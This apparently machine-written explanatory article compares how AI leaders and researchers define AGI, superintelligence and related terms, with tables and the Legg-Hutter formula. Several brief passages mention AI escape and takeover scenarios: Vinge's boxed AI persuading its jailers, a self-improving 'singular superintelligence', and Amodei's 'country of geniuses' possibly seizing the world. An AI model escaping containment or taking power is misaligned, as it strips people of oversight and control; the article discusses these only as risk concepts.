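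Son still uses the figure of 10,000 in his definition of ASI. In June 2025 he told shareholders that he wanted SoftBank to be the leading platform provider of the ASI era within ten years, according to Kaohoon International's *SoftBank Vows to Lead ‘Artificial Super Intelligence’ Revolution With Aggressive Bets*. A year later, aged 68, he said he would stay in charge into his seventies to bring ASI about and compared SoftBank to a goose that lays golden eggs, according to DealStreetAsia's *SoftBank's Son calls talk of a bubble an 'insult to AI'*. SoftBank pursues ASI mostly by investing in other companies, so no researcher has to work from Son's definition.

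### Wu's stages

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, devoted a speech in Hangzhou to superintelligence on 24 September 2025. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), a Substack essay that includes the speech in English, calls it the first time that a major Chinese technology company seriously promoted the idea. Chinese executives had usually talked about AI as a practical tool for industry.

Wu defined AGI as a system with "general human-level cognition" and said that its arrival now seemed inevitable. He called it the beginning of AI's development and described ASI, a later stage, as "intelligence beyond the human, capable of self-iteration and continuous evolution". He said AGI would take over as much as 80% of routine tasks, while ASI would produce "super-scientists" and "super-engineers" who cure diseases and invent new materials.

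He described three stages on the way to ASI:

1. In the "emergence of intelligence", AI learns from humans by training on the text they have written, and acquires general abilities such as conversation and reasoning.
2. In "autonomous action", AI assists humans. It breaks a complex goal into parts, writes software and uses other programs and devices.
3. In "self-iteration", AI surpasses humans. It learns directly from raw data about the physical world and improves its own training and design.

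Wu used the example of a car company to explain why the third stage needs raw data. The company's boss plans next year's model using second-hand information from customer surveys and internal discussions. Wu said an ASI with access to all the data about cars could design far better ones.

Wu included self-improvement in his definition of ASI but, unlike Son, did not say how far beyond people ASI must be. By Wu's definition, a machine that outperformed every human scientist but never changed after its makers finished training it would not be ASI. Good and Chalmers treated self-improvement as something that would probably follow once machines surpassed people.

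AGI has no fixed place among Wu's three stages. The technology news site TechNode (2025) summarised the September version as general intelligence, autonomous action and self-iterating systems. This puts AGI at the first stage, so a listener could think that today's chatbots are already AGI. In November 2025, at a conference in Wuzhen, Wu named the stages as intelligent emergence, AGI and ASI, according to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the business news site TMTPOST. This version moves AGI to the second stage and no longer gives autonomous action a stage of its own.

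Wu presented the roadmap with a promise to spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) that Alibaba had already committed to AI infrastructure over three years, as zhangxinyue reported in *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point*. He also expected the company's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models, which Wu wants to make the "Android of the AI era", and rents out computing power. Each stage of his roadmap needs more computing power than the last, which suits the rental business.

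### Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg, who founded and runs Meta, put the company's AI projects into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 30 June 2025. He appointed Alexandr Wang, former head of the data company Scale AI, as its chief AI officer. In a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained, he told staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight". Meta also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever told Patel that he refused the offer, but his co-founder Gross left to join Meta.

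A month later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wanted to bring personal superintelligence to everyone. He did not define superintelligence or mention AGI. He said others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work and leave humanity "on a dole of its output". Personal superintelligence, he wrote, would instead help each person reach their own goals, have adventures and be a better friend.

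In Zuckerberg's phrase "personal superintelligence", "personal" describes who directs the machine, not how capable it is. His examples require less ability than "superintelligence" suggests. Helping somebody be a better friend, for instance, does not obviously take an intellect beyond the best human minds. Zuckerberg himself said in an interview that some people would use their superintelligence on grand problems, but that much of what people care about is "relatively simpler things in their lives". Siegler, a technology commentator who quoted the interview at length in *The Endless Rebranding of AI*, called the phrase marketing.

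Meta's later announcements support the reading of personal superintelligence as a product. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which presented the new laboratory's first model that April, describes personal superintelligence as "an assistant that can help anyone, anywhere" with what matters most to them. The examples include planning a family trip to Florida and ranking the snacks on an airport shelf by protein. This description sets no level of ability, and many assistants already on the market would satisfy it.

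Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay by the count of Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. He used "superintelligence" in at least three senses:

- At the start it is an ability "beyond human capacity", which people will use to discover and create extraordinary new things.
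- In the passages about daily life it is an agent that plans baking recipes with his daughter and watches him exercise.
- In an argument about fairness he imagined a "superintelligent lawyer" and a "cybersecurity superintelligence", each of which excels in one field. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, so everyone should have one.

In a fourth passage, Zuckerberg described the danger of an AI that improves its own efficiency until it commands more intelligence than everyone else combined and becomes "the singular superintelligence we fear". Good and Vinge wrote about a similar machine. Zuckerberg proposes giving everyone a superintelligence so that no single one dominates. This would work only if the personal agents together were capable enough to check the dangerous machine. Assistants that only plan recipes could not do that, so his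 safety argument depends on the strong sense of "superintelligence", even though his product examples rely on the weak one.

Around the end of August 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that fills out forms, makes reservations and pays bills. At the company's developer conference in September, Zuckerberg said he expected Muse to "grow into the personal superintelligence" that billions of people would use, according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026).

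In October Meta released two new models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and reported their results on the Personal Superintelligence Index. The larger model scored 59.1, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 55.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 54.5, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. These scores rank the models against each other but do not show how they compare with people, which a test of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would have to measure.

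Two months before the August essay, OpenAI had promised a "personal AGI", a capable assistant that works for its owner. The other company calls much the same product superintelligence.

### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, was already speaking of "humanist superintelligence" in July 2025. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Siegler, he said he cared more about hard social problems such as energy and medical care than about "AGI or superintelligence for its own sake". On 6 November he announced a team to build humanist superintelligence. Goldman and Kahn (2025) noted in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had until then barred the company from doing its own AGI research. Suleyman leads the team, with Karén Simonyan as chief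 scientist, and expected the team to need several years to reach the frontier of research.

*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), the essay that accompanied the announcement, distinguishes AGI from superintelligence more clearly than anything by Zuckerberg or Sutskever. Suleyman wrote that people often see AGI as the point where AI can match human performance at all tasks, and that superintelligence is when it can go far beyond that. Such a system would have an open-ended ability to learn how to learn, so it would probably keep improving across "all conceivable activities".

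He then said he did not want to build that, because nobody he had met could say how to guarantee the safety of a system intended to keep getting smarter than its makers. Since the system would keep changing, he said, people would have to contain and align it constantly and forever, and every laboratory and government would have to take part.

His alternative is humanist superintelligence, which he described as "problem-oriented" systems that "tend towards the domain specific". He ruled out an unlimited entity with a high degree of autonomy. This description restricts both the range of a system's abilities and its freedom to act. The two restrictions are independent, since a company could keep a very general system under tight control, and a system able only to trade shares could act without supervision.

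Suleyman's main example is medicine. Microsoft built a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and tested it on The New England Journal of Medicine's case challenges, in which readers diagnose a patient from the symptoms. He reported that the system diagnosed up to 85% of cases correctly, whereas human doctors reached about 20% at most and ordered many more expensive tests. He saw this as progress towards "medical superintelligence", which he expected within a few years.

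A "medical superintelligence" is a narrow superhuman AI, which lacks the generality that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires. If excellence in one field were enough, Deep Blue would have counted as a superintelligence in 1997 for its chess.

The required level of performance may be lower too. Suleyman wrote that medical superintelligence would mean "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics". As worded, a system as good as a leading specialist in every branch of diagnosis would qualify, although he had just defined superintelligence as going far beyond human performance. His test results suggest that he hopes for more than matching experts.

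Suleyman's proposal is safer because it drops generality. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion works only if the machine can design better machines, and a program that reads scans and orders blood tests cannot. Vinge's prisoner escapes by persuading the jailers, which takes social skills that such a program would also lack. Suleyman argued that a series of domain-specific systems "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges".

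However, some of the applications he lists are hard to reconcile with the restriction. The first, an AI companion that would help everyone learn, be productive and feel supported, is a general assistant much like Zuckerberg's. The clean energy item covers new materials, batteries and nuclear fusion, which would need broad scientific ability. Enough specialised systems, working together under a coordinating program, could also come to resemble Bostrom's collective superintelligence. Microsoft would then have to rely on the restriction on autonomy to keep the combined system within bounds.

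Some reporters didn't distinguish AGI from superintelligence. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) said the terms "both refer broadly" to AI that can equal or surpass human intelligence across many disciplines. Goldman and Kahn defined superintelligence much more strictly, as systems that might be wiser than all of humanity combined, and called Microsoft's use of the word "better marketing than science" for now. Siegler noted that The Wall Street Journal treated the two terms as one, and that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded its rival xAI, was using "AGI" in his lawsuits against OpenAI.

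### A level, a product and a speciality

These leaders use "superintelligence" for three things, and a company would have to do something different to achieve each one.

| What the word names | Who uses it this way | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| A level of ability | Son; Wu; Suleyman, when he defines the term in general; Zuckerberg, when he writes about danger | A machine far beyond people across nearly all tasks |
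| A product for individuals | Zuckerberg, in "personal superintelligence" | An assistant that many people use for their own aims |
| Expert performance in one field | Suleyman, in "medical superintelligence"; Sutskever, on specialised AI; Zuckerberg, on lawyers and cybersecurity | A system that matches or beats the specialists in that field |

Sutskever's comparison of superintelligence to an eager 15-year-old belongs mostly in the first row. But the ability he describes is the ability to learn, so observers could not confirm it on the day of release. They would have to see how quickly the system mastered new work.

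Good, Vinge and Bostrom thought the first kind of success would transform or endanger the world. The other two are easier to reach. Meta could declare Muse a personal superintelligence once it was good and popular enough, and Microsoft could announce a medical superintelligence after a convincing trial against specialists. Neither announcement would mean that a machine had surpassed people in general ability, or even that it had reached AGI.

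## Founders who prefer another term or set their goal at AGI

Some of the best-known people in AI have not made superintelligence their stated goal. Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, avoids both "AGI" and "superintelligence" and writes about "powerful AI". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still aims for AGI, but his definition requires more than OpenAI's. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to start AMI Labs, argues that general intelligence does not exist, even in people.

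### Amodei's powerful AI

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), described the good that AI might do in the five to ten years after it reached a certain level, so he first had to say what the level was. He expected a model similar in form to the language models of the time, with six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
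2. It can do whatever a person working remotely can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and does so more skilfully than the most capable people in the world.
3. It can work alone for hours, days or weeks on a task, as a smart employee would, and asks for clarification when necessary.
4. It has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
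5. Its makers can use the computers that trained it to run millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Slow equipment or software may hold the copies back.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, and some may have extra training for particular jobs.

Amodei summarised all this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition almost unchanged in January 2026, in an essay about the technology's dangers.

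A machine could have the first property without the second, because it could be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and still be worse than the best people at some computer work. Amodei also did not say how much better the machine must be.

The speed figure in Amodei's definition described existing systems. He noted that the models of 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. Developers were also already running many copies of each model, thousands or perhaps tens of thousands by his estimate in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. The main things those models lacked were the intelligence and the ability to work alone.

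### One copy and a country of copies

A single copy of Amodei's system would meet most definitions of AGI. It would have the "general human-level cognition" that Eddie Wu of Alibaba requires, and would outperform people at any paid work they do on a computer. OpenAI's Charter refers to "most economically valuable work", some of which is physical, so whether one copy met that definition might depend on the robots available to it. One copy would also roughly reach the middle level of Chalmers's scale, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

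It is less clear that one copy would be a superintelligence. A machine slightly better than a Nobel laureate would meet Amodei's definition, but Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter" than the best human brains.

The copies as a group come much closer to superintelligence. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much work in a year as ten million people, if the work could be divided among them. Their number and coordination fit what Bostrom later called collective superintelligence, and their speed fits his speed superintelligence. They would not necessarily have his third form, quality superintelligence, because Amodei does not require any copy to do intellectual work that no person could do.

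Amodei described a more formidable collection in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser who learns that a country of 50 million people has appeared, each "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". For every cognitive action other countries can take, this one can take ten. Including statesmen adds some of the social skill that Bostrom wanted, and "much more capable" is a higher standard than "smarter". Amodei thought such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

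Amodei's term "powerful AI" covers both what other founders call AGI and what they call superintelligence. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank sees a wide gap in ability between the two. Amodei says the developer gets from one genius to a country of them almost immediately, by copying. He told Fridman that people outside the field might picture a single machine, but "you have millions of them right away".

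Bostrom excluded companies from his definition of superintelligence because a company is not a single intellect. The same reasoning could exclude Amodei's million cooperating programs, which would then count as a very large number of AGIs. A national security adviser would have the same reasons to worry whichever term is used.

### Why the Amodeis set "AGI" aside

In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei called AGI an imprecise term that had gathered "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He also suggested "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as an alternative, but it has not caught on.

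As a further reason, Amodei told Fridman that people in 1995 might have talked about all the things they would do once they had supercomputers. Computers got faster and made those things possible, but they never turned into a new kind of machine called a supercomputer. Amodei thinks AI improves along a similar smooth curve. He accepts "AGI" as a name for gradual progress up to and past human ability, but not for a separate event.

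By July 2025 he was blunter, calling both "AGI" and "superintelligence" "totally meaningless" in an interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. He compared them to marketing terms and said that he never used them in public, which was a slight exaggeration. In the 2024 essay, he refers to the "post-AGI world" when criticising how other people talk, and considers whether particle physicists would do much better if they were "superintelligent".

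The supercomputer comparison also counts against Amodei's own term, "powerful AI". He introduced it as the "threshold" from which he counts five to ten years, but on a smooth curve that point is no more a natural threshold than AGI is. His definition is still more useful than the bare word "AGI", because people can check its parts separately. They can measure how long a model works unaided, or how many copies a data centre can run, without first agreeing on what general intelligence is.

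Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president, objects to the term for a different reason. She told CNBC in January 2026 that asking when AI would be as capable as a human had once been useful, but that "by some definitions of that, we've already surpassed that" (Tech Newsday, *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says*, 2026). Her main example was programming. She said that Claude, Anthropic's model, still could not do many things that people can, and concluded that the idea of AGI was perhaps "not wrong, but just outdated" (Briefly, *Anthropic's president says the idea of AGI may already be outdated*).

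Her argument depends on AI's abilities being uneven, and would hold even if progress came in sudden jumps. A machine that is ahead of people in some fields and behind in others does not become as capable as a human on any single date. But uneven ability makes the term AGI outdated only if AGI means matching people on average or in a few important fields. Someone who defines it as matching people in every field can reply that Claude has not reached AGI yet.

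### Hassabis's demanding AGI

Hassabis says AGI must match humans in every field. He ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He wrote at the time that he had been working towards AGI his whole life, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

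Hassabis gave his fullest definition of AGI at Davos that January. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) asked whether he agreed with Sam Altman, who wished everyone would accept that we had already passed AGI. Hassabis answered "absolutely not" and said that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term for commercial gain. Dario Amodei also objects to the term's use in marketing, but he wants to drop it, whereas Hassabis wants to defend what he considers its scientific meaning.

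For Hassabis, AGI is a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all", including those behind the highest human achievements. In physics, the system must be able to produce a new theory, as Einstein did with general relativity, and not just solve a problem. In art, it must be able to found a new genre, as he said Picasso and Mozart did. He then added physical intelligence, with elite athletes as the standard, but in July 2026 he mentioned only the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026).

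Kantrowitz suggested that people would call such a system a superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans have done all these things. He reserves "superintelligence" for what no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or taking in data directly from weather satellites.

Hassabis compares AGI with everything that human brains have collectively achieved. No one person has had the abilities of Einstein, Mozart and an elite athlete, so an AGI in his sense would have a wider range of abilities than anyone who has ever lived.

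This makes his AGI harder to reach than OpenAI's. Very few jobs require a new theory of physics, so a system could outperform people at most of the world's paid work without producing one. Such a system would meet the Charter's definition but not his. OpenAI's definition is stricter in one respect, because its system must outperform people and his only has to match them.

Hassabis has also proposed a test for AGI in which developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes him as saying that a system that passed would be AGI. But the test covers only one of the abilities he asks for. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that he said at a summit in New Delhi in February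 2026 that developers also had to fix AI's "jagged intelligence", his term for the way systems win mathematics medals and then make elementary mistakes. A machine could rediscover relativity and still have that fault. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use to train a model.

In New Delhi, Hassabis also mentioned a gap in continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after release. He treats this ability as part of the definition of AGI. "When we say general, we mean general learning," he told Kantrowitz.

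Amodei thinks AI could transform the world even if it could not absorb new information. In a July 2025 interview, he imagined ten million Nobel-winning biologists who could no longer read new textbooks or learn anything new, and said they would still make many breakthroughs. He expected developers to overcome this limitation but did not think much depended on it.

If Amodei is right, something close to his "country of geniuses" could exist before Hassabis would accept that AGI had arrived. Other people might already consider it superintelligence because of its scale. By October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within a few years but still defined it by the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

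### LeCun's case against "general"

LeCun denies that people have the general intelligence Hassabis wants to match. On a podcast in December 2025, he called the concept "complete BS". He said people think of themselves as general only because they cannot imagine the problems that are beyond them (Fast Company, 2025). He gave the example of chess, which he said people "suck" at because their brains have too little memory to search many possible moves.

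Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He used "general" to mean that the brain's design could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

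In February 2026, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues made the fuller case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which proposes a replacement for AGI as the goal of AI research. LeCun is the third of the paper's four authors. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival and poor at most others. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because writing a program that beats him is no longer especially difficult.

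Goldfeder and colleagues say that a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they find that the usual definitions of AGI fail:

- Definitions that cover every computable task are not feasible. The authors rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method works best on every problem. They add that a system with finite resources cannot become strong at an unlimited number of tasks.
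- Definitions based on human abilities are not consistent, because they call a limited set of abilities "general".
- The definition in OpenAI's Charter is not possible to assess, because testers would need an ever-growing collection of tasks.

They count Hassabis's definition among the inconsistent ones. The version they quote, from a 2024 article in *Science*, requires AGI to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". That is looser than "all, and I mean all", although he said in February 2026 that his definition had never changed.

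They also answer his point about what brains could learn in theory. They write that people, with finite memory, time and attention, handle only a tiny part of the space of possible problems. They have the better argument on this point, at least about goals, because any programmable computer could run every computable procedure if it had unlimited time and memory. Such a property is little help in deciding what a real machine should be able to do.

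Developers can aim for human-level generality even if people are not fully general. Fast Company reported that researchers who disagree with LeCun say people can be generalists without being the best at everything, especially compared with a calculator. Generality can be a matter of degree. Suppose a test contains 1,000 varied tasks, of which a calculator can do 5, a person 400 and some machine 700. The machine is more general than the person, though neither is fully general. Developers could aim to match the person's score or far exceed it.

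The machine's total of 700 tasks would not by itself show that it had reached Hassabis's AGI, because the 700 might leave out some of the person's 400. Testers would have to check those 400 separately, but they would not have to claim that the 400 include every possible problem.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a theoretical measure of this kind in 2007. It averages a system's success over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues reject it because no finite system could do well on so many tasks. That is a good reason not to make a near-perfect score the goal, but a measure can still rank two systems that both fall far short of the maximum. Their stronger objection is that the formula is hard to turn into a practical test, which Legg and Hutter acknowledged.

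Goldfeder and colleagues anticipated the objection that they were only arguing about a word, and answered that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. They also argued that the belief that human intelligence is general has led researchers to aim at imitating people, which they considered too modest a goal. This is a fair criticism of the label "general", but it does not show that a definition such as Hassabis's fails to specify a goal.

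Their own goal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They expect specialised systems to do best, and think that different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry.

The definition is much broader than the talk of specialisation suggests. A system that could learn to beat people at every human task would exceed Hassabis's AGI once it had learned to do so. Such a system closely resembles Ilya Sutskever's superintelligent 15-year-old. Although LeCun and his co-authors have dropped the word "general", they are still aiming for what Sutskever calls superintelligence.

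SAI also has the assessment problem that Goldfeder and colleagues found in OpenAI's Charter. If one system learns chess in an hour and driving in a month, and another does the reverse, which one adapts faster overall depends on how much each skill counts. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks outside human ability only if they have "utility", but leave defining it to later work. Amazon's phrase "useful general intelligence" has the same gap, since someone still has to decide which abilities are useful.

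## How far above human ability each definition sets the bar

A definition of AGI or superintelligence compares a machine with people, so it has to specify which people, how broad a range of tasks, and how much better or faster the machine must be. Changing any of these can change whether a system qualifies. A program that translates between a hundred languages easily beats the average adult, who speaks one or two, but it may do worse than most professional translators in any one of those languages.

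*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how AI might develop after AGI, gives the most detailed pair of definitions. Its fourteen authors include Shane Legg, the company co-founder who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel. The table compares the paper's definitions with those of other companies and leaders.

| Whose definition | Term | Comparison group | Breadth | Margin or speed |
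|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | AGI | Humans | Most economically valuable work | Better |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Superintelligence | The smartest humans, with AI assistance | Not given | Better |
| Genewein and colleagues | AGI | The median person | Most cognitive tasks | Roughly equal |
| Genewein and colleagues | ASI | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks | Better, and about 10 times faster or more |
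| Hassabis | AGI | The highest human achievements | All cognitive capabilities | Equal |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | Nobel Prize winners | Most relevant fields | Better, at 10 to 100 times human speed, in millions of copies |
| Son | AGI | Humans | Not given | 1 to 10 times smarter |
| Son | ASI | Humans, or the most intelligent person | Not given | 10,000 times smarter |
| Wu | AGI | Humans | General cognition | Equal |
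| Wu | ASI | Humans | Not given | Better, and self-improving |
| Suleyman | Superintelligence | Humans | All tasks | Far better |
| Zuckerberg | Superintelligence | Humans | Not given | Better |
| Sutskever | Superintelligence | Human learners | Any job, once learned | Not given |

About half of these definitions mention humans without saying which ones. The omission matters most in specialised fields. The median adult cannot prove a new theorem in research mathematics, so a machine that proves even an easy one has surpassed the median adult, though it may still be worse than every working mathematician. The choice of group makes little difference for following a conversation or recognising a face, because the median person is nearly as good at these as the best.

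The two terms also overlap. Hassabis's definition of AGI requires a machine to match Einstein in physics and Mozart in music. Some of the definitions of superintelligence in the table set a lower bar, because they require only that a machine be better than people, without specifying which people or which tasks.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

Google DeepMind researchers had tried to make the bar more exact in *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, Legg among them. They rated systems on performance and generality separately. Above "no AI", their scale has five levels of performance:

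1. Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile
4. Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
5. Superhuman: better than everyone

Each level has one box for narrow systems and another for general ones. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprints the grid, which lists the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow Virtuoso systems and marks Virtuoso AGI as "not yet achieved". Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at the Emerging level of AGI and called a general system at the top level artificial superintelligence.

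The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at translating Japanese, a system must match the median person who can translate Japanese. The standard would be far easier to meet if it included all adults, because most of them can't translate Japanese at all.

The top levels each cover a wide range of ability. If a million people can program, 10,000 are at or above the 99th percentile, and the best of them may be far better than the rest. A machine that narrowly beats the best programmer reaches the same level as one that beats everyone by an enormous margin. The scale also compares machines only with individuals. No single engineer can design an airliner, but a company can, so a machine could be Superhuman on this scale and still be much less capable than the company.

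### A whole research field as the standard

Genewein and colleagues set a lower bar for AGI and a much higher one for ASI. Their AGI is about as intelligent as a single person or, more concretely, performs at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They say this corresponds to the Competent level of 2023. Their bar seems easier to reach, however, because the Competent level compares machines only with people who have the relevant skills, and the median person lacks most specialised skills.

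They do not expect any machine to perform at exactly the median human level on every task. Models already surpass people in many respects, so the first to become an AGI will do so by catching up at the remaining tasks, and it will be superhuman at many others from the start.

Their ASI must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. This excludes AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold, which are each superhuman in only one field. They chose groups as the standard to avoid deciding whether a system running as millions of copies is one intellect or many. That same question made it unclear whether Amodei's "country of geniuses" is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

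Comparing an ASI with a group of people creates its own problem, because people become more capable as their tools improve. A group could even match an ASI at any task by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit the group to the technology of 2010 and ten years of work. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem under those limits. It must also work faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

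If the group has 30,000 members, it does 300,000 person-years of work in ten years, equal to 7,500 forty-year careers. A system ten times as fast must do the same work in one year. That would take 300,000 copies that each do the work of one expert at human speed, or 30,000 copies at ten times human speed.

Amodei's powerful AI would easily supply that amount of labour. A million copies at ten times human speed would finish the 300,000 person-years of work in about eleven days if the work could be divided perfectly, but in real projects later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Genewein and colleagues also compare the ASI with the best result a large group could achieve, even if that result comes from its best member alone. A million copies of a good but unexceptional scientist could therefore supply all the labour and still fail to match that result.

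The speed requirement does not suit every task. The authors list real time among the limits on any ASI, since experiments that nobody can simulate accurately have to run for their full length. If a trial has to follow patients for ten years to show whether a drug prevents dementia, greater intelligence cannot shorten it to one. The requirement makes sense for tasks that consist mostly of thinking, or for the thinking part of a larger project.

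A large gap separates this ASI from an AGI at the level of the median person. A system that performed at expert level on a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would fall into that gap. Genewein and colleagues remark that such a system would "arguably also constitute a form of artificial superintelligence", because no person is an expert in everything, but they do not name it. Hassabis's AGI belongs in this gap or above it. He ran Google DeepMind when the paper came out, but the company's researchers would have placed his AGI well above theirs.

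The paper also discusses an alternative test for ASI, "human obsolescence". A system would pass if it did virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of people. Chess programs have reached this point at chess, where a grandmaster who overrules the program usually makes its play worse. Across all fields, this bar could be considerably higher than the paper's own, since people who work with a very capable AI may keep improving its results long after it has overtaken people who work without one.

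Genewein and colleagues rejected this test partly because its name can mislead readers into thinking that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add nothing to the system's thinking, somebody would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile. OpenAI's April 2026 definition comes close to the same test if the smartest humans may use the system itself as their assistant.

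### The Legg-Hutter score

Genewein and colleagues justify their loose wording with a formal measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter, another of the paper's authors, published in 2007. Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues rejected it as a goal for research, but here it serves to show what kind of quantity intelligence might be. The formula is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

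- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning the machine or person whose intelligence the formula measures.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which combines a situation that the agent can act in with a rule for rewarding what it does. A game of chess with a point for winning is an example.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1.
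- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score, the weighted sum of its rewards over all environments.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Success in the simpler one therefore counts 1,024 times as much, though complex environments far outnumber simple ones.

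Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more likely. It updates those probabilities as it observes the results of its actions, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Genewein and colleagues call this upper limit on intelligence universal AI and place ASI somewhere below it.

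The formula marks no special point between the human level and that limit. Water boils at 100°C at sea level, which gives people a natural reason to draw a line there on the temperature scale, but nobody knows of a similar change on the Legg-Hutter scale. An agent slightly better than a person scores slightly higher, and another agent could always fall between any two scores. So anyone who wants a boundary between AGI and ASI has to choose one. Genewein and colleagues say they don't need an exact threshold, only a significant difference in score between the two.

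However, the score is impossible to compute, so nobody can use it to check their choice or to place a person or an existing model on the scale. The score also measures how well an agent learns over its lifetime, so the paper says that AIXI should be compared to a method for training a language model, not to the finished model. Sutskever's eager 15-year-old fits this idea of intelligence better than an experienced professional does.

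The score also treats weaknesses differently from the paper's definition of ASI. It is an average, so success in some environments can make up for failure in others. AIXI has the highest possible score, but it does not get the highest reward in every environment, and a specialised program may beat it on a particular set of tests. An ASI has to outperform the experts at virtually everything, so a machine could far exceed people on the Legg-Hutter scale and still not be an ASI because it was poor at a few things that people care about.

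### A famous proof and some office work

The AI systems of late 2026 show how much this difference matters. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day. Since September, mathematicians had also used AI to solve hundreds of other long-standing problems.

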